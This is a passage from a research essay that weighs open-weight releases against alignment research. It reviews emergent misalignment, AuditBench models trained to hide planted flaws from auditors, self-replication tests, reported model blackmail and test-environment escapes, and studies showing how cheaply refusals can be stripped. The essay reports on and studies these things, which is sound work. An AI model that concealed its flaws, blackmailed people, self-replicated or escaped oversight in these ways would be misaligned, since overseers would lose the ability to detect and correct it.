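Open-weight models go wrong more easily than two out of 12 suggests, because insecure code is a weak trigger. The Bonn team used harmful advice, which affected all four of its models. Drake and Eberstadt found the same contrast within one family of models. After full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers about 0.3% of the time when trained on insecure code and about 22% of the time when trained on bad medical advice. Even the version with 7 billion weights reached about 24% with the medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models above 200 billion weights, but that threshold doesn't apply to openly harmful advice.

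### Competing explanations

Giordani argued in July 2025 that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away a model's earlier alignment training and lets older behaviour return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the aligned model; and the aligned model after training on insecure code. The aligned model assigned a low probability to a reply in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base model and the model trained on insecure code assigned it similar, much higher probabilities. This comparison requires the base model, which Alibaba publishes alongside the aligned one.

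Drake and Eberstadt tested the erosion account in July 2026 and found that it could not fully explain the misalignment. They measured whether fine-tuning moved a model's activations back towards those of the unaligned original. Training on insecure code and training on secure code both did this by about the same amount, but the models trained on secure code behaved well. The misaligned model differed because its activations also moved along another direction, the one associated with misaligned answers. Only LoRA training on insecure code produced that movement.

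They think the training method matters because the model already contains something like a misaligned persona, a character that would write insecure code and also say hostile things. A low-rank LoRA addition has too few adjustable numbers to learn the coding habit separately, so training strengthens the existing persona instead. Full fine-tuning can learn the narrow habit alone. Consistent with this explanation, the misalignment rate fell as the LoRA rank rose: 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

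The tests of cause and effect gave less consistent results. Adding the persona direction to a model that had never trained on the insecure code had a small effect, producing misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%, so a developer who tried to prevent misalignment this way could make it worse. All of these results come from one family of models.

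In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether they could predict before fine-tuning which prompts would later draw harmful answers. They used six open-weight models and four sets of training data, in 12 combinations. They ran 822 user prompts and the training prompts through each original model and measured how far each user prompt's activations were from the training average. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each model, which probably makes the prediction look stronger than it would be for a single prompt.

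The Chicago team uses this pattern to argue against a general evil persona. Models that were only instructed to be evil gave more harmful answers on average, but showed no consistent relationship with distance. As further evidence, the team compared persona directions in Olmo 3.1 32B. The directions from training on bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

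That is strong evidence against one universal switch, but weaker evidence against personas of any kind, since Drake and Eberstadt also found that different training data produced only partly shared directions. A pattern can cause misbehaviour in one fine-tuned model without doing so in all of them.

Part of the difficulty is that every team has used different models, data and training settings. Domingues and colleagues responded in November with a benchmark that trains eight open-weight models with the same procedure on 13 datasets and compares nearly all results with controls trained on the same prompts. It measures eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items, rather than a single misalignment rate. Models with almost the same rate on Betley's eight questions often misbehaved in quite different ways. The team trained each model only once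 on each dataset, so some of the variation may be chance, but the result is a reason to be cautious about explanations that account only for a single misalignment rate.

### AuditBench

Emergent misalignment is easy to notice in conversation, whereas the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) conceal their flaws. The team built them to compare tools for finding those flaws. Most of the team are Anthropic staff or fellows, but they could publish every model because they started from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

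Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations on AI safety, and a third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The team made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to reveal it.

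Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrating it and half ordinary. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. At this stage many of the models confessed when asked. The team then used an automated attacker to extract confessions, had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. This method, called KTO, made those models the most secretive. The team also trained and released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, but did not audit them.

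The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It talks to the target and uses any extra tool it has. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if another language model judges that any of them is right. With 13 sets of tools and 16 attempts per model, there are more than 11,000 audits. Ten guesses is generous, and because every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, the success rate includes no penalty for false accusations.

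Some of the tools need only inputs and outputs. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in text completion it continues a piece of raw text with no chat format at all. Each of these also came in a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Petri is an automated program that turns short instructions into test conversations, which the agent could read. The overall success rates were:

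| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were two forms of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens shows which words the activations in a middle layer already point to, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the five did as well overall as the scaffolded black-box tools. On the easiest group, the models trained on documents without KTO, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With KTO, they lowered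 it by three to four percentage points.

Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance most because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. Sparse autoencoders generally helped little but sometimes made a large difference. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with activation oracles. Even in this case, scaffolded prefilling and text completion did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

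These results don't show that a model's internals contain less evidence than its answers. The black-box tools were no better than plain chat until a helper model wrote the prompts, and the agent often failed to use the white-box evidence it had. For one model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better. Text completion and user sampling require control over the format around the text, which many chat APIs don't offer, so some of the tools that did best here are unavailable to many customers of closed models.

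How the team trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents without KTO, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with KTO. In that hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

If the training recipe can more than halve the success rate, a high score may reflect the recipe more than the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that models with deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to audit than models whose flaws develop gradually in ordinary training.

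Minder and colleagues had already found that planted flaws can leave obvious traces. They ran the altered models and the originals on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When translated into words, the differences often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, they yielded culinary terms. An agent given these clues was more than twice as good as one limited to chat at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

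In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether more realistic training makes flaws harder to find. They planted three harmless quirks in small OLMo and Gemma models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they added the quirk to the data for one of OLMo's final training stages, which they could do only because Ai2 publishes that data. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret.

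Quirks were even harder to identify in models that had learned them from another organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. These models have about a billion weights and quirks such as a fondness for Italian food, so they are very different from a large model that conceals sabotage. Still, the results show that a tool's score on one kind of organism is a poor predictor of its score on another.

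In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reply that researchers can build better organisms. They examined 80 published Gemma models trained to follow a secret rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Training had taught the models to answer with a single yes or no, and some could no longer give any explanation. Their general chat scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Retraining with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, repaired much of the damage.

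Their other suggestion is to blend the flawed model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original model's weights, W₁ is the flawed model's weights, and q is the share taken from W₁. If a weight was 0.40 before training and 0.60 afterwards, setting q to 0.75 gives 0.55. A lower q keeps more of the original model's abilities but weakens the flaw, so researchers look for a value that preserves both. This technique also needs both sets of weights.

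Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of Szablewski's OLMo models and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk better in those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The apparent conflict with the finding that realistic organisms are harder to read arises because the two teams mean different things by realism. Szablewski and colleagues varied how the quirk got into the model, while Wang and colleagues looked at how well the rest of the model still worked. A crude training method can make a quirk easier to detect, but it can also make it harder to detect by damaging the model.

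The objection is most serious for benchmark scores. AuditBench's 58% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of catching a real hidden loyalty. Comparisons between tools are somewhat more reliable, particularly where they hold across several training methods, and a tool that fails on crude planted flaws is unlikely to do well on subtle natural ones. The objection applies less to emergent misalignment, because researchers plant only the narrow habit and the broader hostility develops without any examples of it. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which emergent misalignment appeared after models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in a company's production training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

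Wang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by planting flaws that a medical model might pick up from its data. One of their models is too quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and another recommends lower doses for Asian patients. Healthier versions of these models again gave auditors a better chance of finding the bias. But the team still planted the biases, and did not test whether the same tools would find one that a model had learned on its own.

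## How much alignment research needs weights that anyone can download?

Alignment researchers outside the large companies mostly work on public weights, but they don't always need them. Some of their experiments would have worked through an API. Others needed weights, but a small model or one several years old would have worked as well. If developers released fewer models, the harm to alignment research would depend on how many experiments need the weights of a large, recent model.

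### GPT-2

Until 2019, AI researchers normally published a model's code and weights along with the paper, so that others could check the results. Shevlane writes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, that the best description of a model is the model itself. OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on eight million web pages. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only the smallest version, with 117 million weights, because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many would and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

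OpenAI then released the larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and let outside partners test them first. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the next largest version's 6.72. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, cites minimal evidence of misuse as one reason for continuing the releases. In November, OpenAI published the full version's weights, mainly to help people detect text that GPT-2 had written.

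Interpretability researchers also use downloadable weights to study how models work internally. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To answer "Mary", the model has to notice that "John" has already appeared twice. They intervened on the model's internals and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. They sorted the heads into seven groups. As far as they knew, nobody had explained a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end on that scale before.

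*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) later did the same for three-letter acronyms, and *What Survives Distillation?* (October 2026) compared GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a linguistics paper, likens GPT-2 small to the white mice used in biology, because researchers can control its training precisely and because it is too weak to get through an experiment by memorization alone.

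OpenAI released GPT-2 small on the first day and held back the largest model for nine months. Interpretability researchers have used the largest model much less than the small one, so the delay probably slowed their work very little. GPT-2 shows that public weights can be useful in ways their developer did not plan, but it is weak evidence that a developer has to publish its most capable model to get that benefit.

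### The case for releasing larger models

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers working with donated computing power, made safety research an explicit reason for release. In 2021 it was building a free counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API. EleutherAI argued that interpretability researchers need the model itself, and that some abilities worth studying, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, appear only in large models. The group also thought the first truly transformative AI might be little more than a scaled-up version of such a model. If so, researchers could start studying similar models while they were still fairly harmless. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so another model of that size was unlikely to cause one.

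EleutherAI also thought that holding back would protect almost nobody. It estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that simply building a bigger model would work. The figure is a guess, but EleutherAI could name six large models from other organisations, so holding back would not have kept the technology from anyone with money.

EleutherAI did set a limit: it would not have released a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. Its example was a model with one quadrillion weights, about 900 times as many as Amazon's Ergo has. Size has turned out to be a poor basis for that limit, since models far smaller than GPT-3 can now work as agents and GPT-3 could not. The reasoning has held up better, because a release is easier to justify when people already have experience with closed models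 of similar ability. EleutherAI's own releases fit that rule. Its GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3, and its Pythia models, which Heap and colleagues later used for their untrained comparison, are smaller still.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge went further in 2023, arguing that almost every open release up to then had been good for alignment, and that restricting such releases would hurt alignment research more than research on making models more capable. He predicted that no single theoretical breakthrough would solve alignment. He expected progress to come from many people experimenting on real models, which would require them to be able to change the weights. He guessed that even the largest companies each had at most about 50 people working on alignment and interpretability, so perhaps a few hundred in total. He argued that universities and hobbyists could supply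 many times that number and would try a wider range of ideas, because teams inside a company work on large joint projects and the companies follow each other closely.

On his account, capability research depends less on open weights, because companies have a commercial reason to do it whether or not anyone publishes weights, and most people who build products on a model need only an API. But interpretability research requires access to a model's internals, and most methods for controlling a model change its weights or activations.

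Millidge tested this by imagining that developers had stopped releasing large language models in 2019, after Google's BERT and before GPT-2. Researchers could still have trained probes on BERT and studied the internals of image-recognition models. They would have lost nearly all later interpretability work on GPT-2 and Llama, as well as the experiments with alignment training that followed Llama's release. This is a persuasive case against releasing nothing, which few people propose. A harder test would be to imagine that developers had kept releasing small models but withheld the large ones. Millidge doubted that a model like GPT-2 would be enough for alignment research, though he thought a long pause at about GPT-3's level would have been best if the world could have agreed on one.

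He also treated misuse as a problem that laws and regulators could handle, because he did not think the models of 2023 could threaten humanity's survival. He said he would change his mind about open releases if open models came to lead the frontier, or if the releases included agents that could escape their users' control and keep running on their own on the internet.

### Millidge's conditions in late 2026

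Open models trail the best closed models. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the index that Mozilla uses were closed, and the next four were open. The lag has not shrunk steadily. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so if both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. I would not put much weight on this projection, because it extends two short trends and Mozilla campaigns for open source.

 

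*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1, which is also evidence against the gap narrowing steadily.

However, Millidge's argument assumed that open models trailed closed ones by a significant margin. A lead of three or four months is enough time for a developer to notice that a closed model behaves dangerously, but probably not enough for outside researchers to study it and publish a remedy before an open model catches up.

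AI agents that can escape and survive are closer than they were in 2023. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a vulnerable machine in 33% of attempts, the same rate as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. These tests don't show that a model could survive while people try to remove it, and *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not come from an open release.

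Neither condition is fully met, but someone who accepted Millidge's argument in 2023 has less reason to be comfortable with it now. Some open-weight models can already self-replicate in tests, though how well they would do so outside a test remains uncertain.

### What a count of papers can measure

Millidge relied on examples of research that needed weights. Two years later, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counted such research in a sample of papers. The researchers chose eight families of popular, capable open models: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. They searched for papers that named one of these families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family, about 550 in total. They dropped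 papers that only mentioned a model or only sent it prompts. For papers that fine-tuned a model, they checked case by case whether OpenAI's fine-tuning API would have been enough.

That left 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed weights, or 242 without duplicates. The researchers had done the following with them, often more than one thing in the same paper:

| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
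|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continuing the original training on new data | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. In the 129 that used one of these models, researchers only prompted it. The team had to search separately to find eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed OpenAI model. This is good evidence that researchers do a wider range of things with open models, and that commercial APIs have not been a popular substitute.

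It does not show what share of research needs weights, because the team had already removed the papers that could have managed without them. The percentages describe only the 258 papers that remained. The search also missed papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract. And which research needs weights can change when a company changes its API. During the project, OpenAI halved the amount of training data it accepted, from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes, but also added DPO, a training method that many of the papers had needed open weights to use.

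The main limitation for alignment is that Miller and colleagues recorded what researchers did to a model but not why. They would count a team that fine-tunes Llama to answer chemistry questions the same as one that fine-tunes it to hide a flaw. Some of the papers are about safety. One team in Singapore located the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for refusing harmful requests and edited them to resist jailbreaks. Another found that even small edits to a single layer could make a model give unethical answers. But most of the sample comes from computer science and AI in general. It also ends in 2024, before R1 and nearly all the work on emergent misalignment, and leaves out models like Olmo that researchers choose for their published training data.

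The study also gives some reason to doubt Millidge's claim that alignment research depends on weights more than capability research does. Much of the work in the sample made models better or cheaper. In 2021 Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, in a paper since cited more than 4,000 times. In 2022 another university team modified GPT-2 to handle long texts with less memory and computation, and at least seven other papers in the sample used their method. An assessment of GPT-2's release that counts interpretability work as a benefit must also count these advances.

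Millidge could reply that companies would have found such methods anyway because they profit from them, while nobody has the same incentive to do alignment research. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on incentives instead of access. The incentives have also changed somewhat, since leading companies now run alignment teams and publish some of their results.

### Findings that came from closed models

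Many of the best-known alignment findings did not require public weights. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude Opus 4 would deceive and blackmail people (Axios, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, 2025). In Anthropic's stress test of 16 models, some resorted to what the company called malicious insider behaviours, including blackmail, to complete a task (Mawson, *AI breaks through to the other side*, 2026). OpenAI did not know its models would break out of a test environment and steal the answers until they did so.

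These findings are mostly about behaviour, which people can observe by prompting a model. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers who want to study frontier behaviour need state-of-the-art models, and that these have been closed since GPT-2. The companies can also test a model before anyone else has it, an advantage that releasing ordinary weights would not remove.

Other experiments worked equally well on open and closed models. In one of the papers that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 and found that a handful of hostile examples weakened the models' refusals, and that even a harmless dataset weakened them somewhat. In another, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and the first Llama on invented facts of the form "A is B", and neither model could then infer that B is A. Both teams could use OpenAI's service because they had little training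 data and studied only the models' answers.

Public weights mattered more for explaining such findings. Only OpenAI could have examined the internal workings of the hostile GPT-4o, and the competing explanations of emergent misalignment come largely from outside researchers working on open models.

Researchers have not studied blackmail in the same way. A company can report how often its model blackmails someone in a test, but outsiders with only an API can't check whether the model represented the scenario as real. If an open model behaves similarly, they could run the scenario on it and read its activations.

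### Small and old models as substitutes

Much of the research that did need weights used models well behind the frontier. Drake and Eberstadt's July 2026 work on emergent misalignment used Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. AuditBench is from 2026, and its main models are based on Llama 3.3, released in December 2024. Luikham's experiments on lying used the slightly older Llama 3.1. If every developer had waited an extra year before publishing weights, all three teams could still have done the same work at about the same time.

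Cost is one reason. Most of the models in the CSET study have between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they run on one graphics chip or a small group of them. A university team may not be able to do much with the weights of a trillion-parameter model. Older models also come with tools and earlier results to compare against, which is part of why people still study GPT-2.

A delay would have done more harm to research on written reasoning. Boppana and colleagues needed a model that reasons at length before it answers, and older open models did not do this in the same way. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, 130 days after a closed model reached a similar score. If DeepSeek had waited another year, outsiders would have started studying the internals of large reasoning models in 2026, more than a year after companies began selling them.

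Findings from small models can also be wrong for larger ones. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small because it is widely studied, but warns that it may rely on different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* presents work on small models as a foundation for interpreting larger ones, which assumes that at least the methods carry over. Probes and sparse autoencoders have carried over, since researchers now use both on models hundreds of times larger. Whether a particular circuit carries over is much less certain.

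Several phenomena have appeared only, or only reliably, in larger or more capable models:

- Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in very large models, so a team with nothing but small ones might have concluded that GPT-4o was an oddity.
- Boxo and colleagues' probes for deceptive arguments failed on the smallest models.
- In Zhou and Freeman's tests, models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps of copying themselves, but made mistakes when they had to put the steps together.
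- No one has reported an open-weight model doing what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face.

Some of these thresholds may depend on the experiment. The one for emergent misalignment did, because bad medical advice affected small models too. But researchers needed open models of many sizes to discover that the insecure-code result depended on size, so a range of sizes is more useful for this than a single very large release.

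Open models also differ from closed ones in how much alignment training they have had. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on their behaviour under pressure. Closed models averaged 4.05 on a five-point scale and open ones 3.41, and the nine worst were all open. The paper suggests this is probably because major companies invest more in alignment training and in testing their models against attack. Studying why an open model manipulates people may therefore be of little help in understanding a closed model whose developer has worked hard to prevent manipulation. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came seventh overall, so an open model can be a reasonable stand-in for a carefully trained closed one. Such a release may be more useful for alignment research than a larger model with weaker alignment training.

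### What public access adds to access

None of these experiments strictly needed weights that *anyone* can download, since a company could have given the same researchers conditional access to a closed model. The advantage of public weights is that nobody has to choose the researchers in advance. Luikham and Chopra work independently, and it is hard to say whether a company would have selected either of them. Academics contributed to 87% of the papers in the CSET sample, although this is partly because academics publish more than companies do.

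Researchers can also share what they make from public weights, as the AuditBench team did. A downloaded model also stays the same. Miller and colleagues note that when a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

Researchers do not seem to make full use of this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers is a tiny sample, and nobody has had time to replicate a new paper's results before it is published. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated Betley's experiment on open models, which shows how useful a later check can be.

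## Which protections are lost when weights are released?

Anyone, researcher or not, can use public weights without being approved or screened. Most of the protections around a closed model depend on the provider knowing who its users are, or at least seeing what they ask for, so those protections don't apply to a copy running on someone else's machine.

### From refusal to withdrawal

If someone asks a closed model to help break into a hospital's network, it may refuse because its developer trained it to. Of a closed provider's main protections, only this trained refusal is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy refuses as often as the original until somebody alters it.

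If the model doesn't refuse, a filter may still block the request or the answer. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy doesn't include the screening or monitoring. Companies that host GLM-5.3 for customers can add filters, but a criminal who runs the model himself has no reason to add them.

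A provider that monitors requests and keeps records can notice misuse that filters miss, such as fifty questions about software flaws in the same hospital's systems, each of which looks harmless alone. The developer of an open-weight model sees only the requests that pass through its own service, so it loses some of this protection and some of the evidence about how the model is used. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to find out how far open models have spread, what people use them for and what effects they have. This makes estimates of the harm they cause less certain.

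Some providers also check who their users are. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. After that, anyone could use the model without registering.

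A ban works only if the user can't get the same model elsewhere. If Anthropic closes the account of someone who uses Claude to write malware, he needs a false identity or a different model to continue. Z.ai can close his account too, but he can download GLM-5.3 and keep using it.

Providers can also patch a closed model when they learn of a weakness. Anthropic runs a programme for security researchers to report ways around the cyber safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. If Anthropic then changes a filter or retrains the model, the change reaches every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but each user decides whether to install them, and someone exploiting the weakness will keep the old version.

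A developer's last resort is to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. If testers found the same faults in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could warn people and publish a better version, but existing copies and the models others had made from them would keep behaving as before.

Central control also helped spread the fault in GPT-4o, since OpenAI's update replaced the earlier version for its users. A hospital that ran a downloaded model would have kept the version it had tested. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, often recommends local models because nobody can take one away, raise its price or quietly change it. He concedes that this also means nobody can take GLM-5.3, which can build cyberattacks, away from an attacker.

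### Removing the refusals

Protection against misuse of a downloaded model therefore depends mostly on refusals. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined how well GLM-5.2 resisted prompts designed to get around its safeguards. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. But CAISI added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well the model resists these prompts.

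In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection remains when attackers can change the model. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had tried to make tamper-resistant. They tried nine kinds of tampering on the models and searched for the settings that did the most damage. An automated evaluator scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

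The team counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, tampering can look more dangerous than it is, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request and still be of little use to a criminal. When the researchers looked only for the most harmful answers, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

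Even with this condition, at least one kind of tampering raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Not all of them started with strong protection, since the chat version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before any tampering. The five specially protected models either did little better than the rest or lost much of their ability.

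Refusals can also weaken by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores too, though by much less. The chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore put a less safe version online without knowing it.

Most of the models in TamperBench are small, but larger ones don't seem much harder to alter. In early tests with one kind of tampering, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, both higher than the scores of their 8-billion-weight relatives. Vonk, describing an analysis by Anthropic, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, at about $1,200. Many individuals could afford that, and a criminal gang could do so easily.

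### How the gap grows with size

A tampered model may give detailed, convincing answers that are wrong. To estimate how much useful help it could give, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiplied two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = dangerous knowledge × rate of compliance

The first measurement is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly in a relevant field, such as biology. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but answering them takes knowledge that someone making a weapon would also need. The second is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred to check the answers to dangerous requests directly, but they knew of no benchmark for this, and publishing one with correct answers could help attackers.

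The safety gap is the model's score without its safeguards minus its score with them. Here is how it works for two imaginary models:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Compliance with safeguards | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compliance without safeguards | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Capability with safeguards | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Capability without safeguards | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
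| Safety gap | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The two models look almost equally safe with their safeguards on. The large model's refusals were no easier to remove, but without safeguards it is considerably more dangerous than the small one because it contains more knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the stripped ones complied with up to 95%. The gap in dangerous help between the original and stripped models therefore grew with size, as it did in the Qwen2.5 family. One of the two removal methods also left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged, so an attacker can remove the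 safeguards without making the model noticeably worse.

The score is better for comparing models than for estimating harm. Guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so a model that knew nothing but agreed to every request would still score about 0.25. The multiplication also uses accuracy on harmless questions in place of accuracy on dangerous requests, so the score is too high if a model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. The two model families date from 2024, and their safeguards were not designed to survive tampering.

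But the comparison does reveal a problem with pre-release testing, because a developer who tests its models only with their safeguards in place will see little change in risk as the models grow. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public reports of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. As far as they could tell, Meta and Alibaba had tested their models only in this way, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1 at all.

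### Why closed models are still easier to protect

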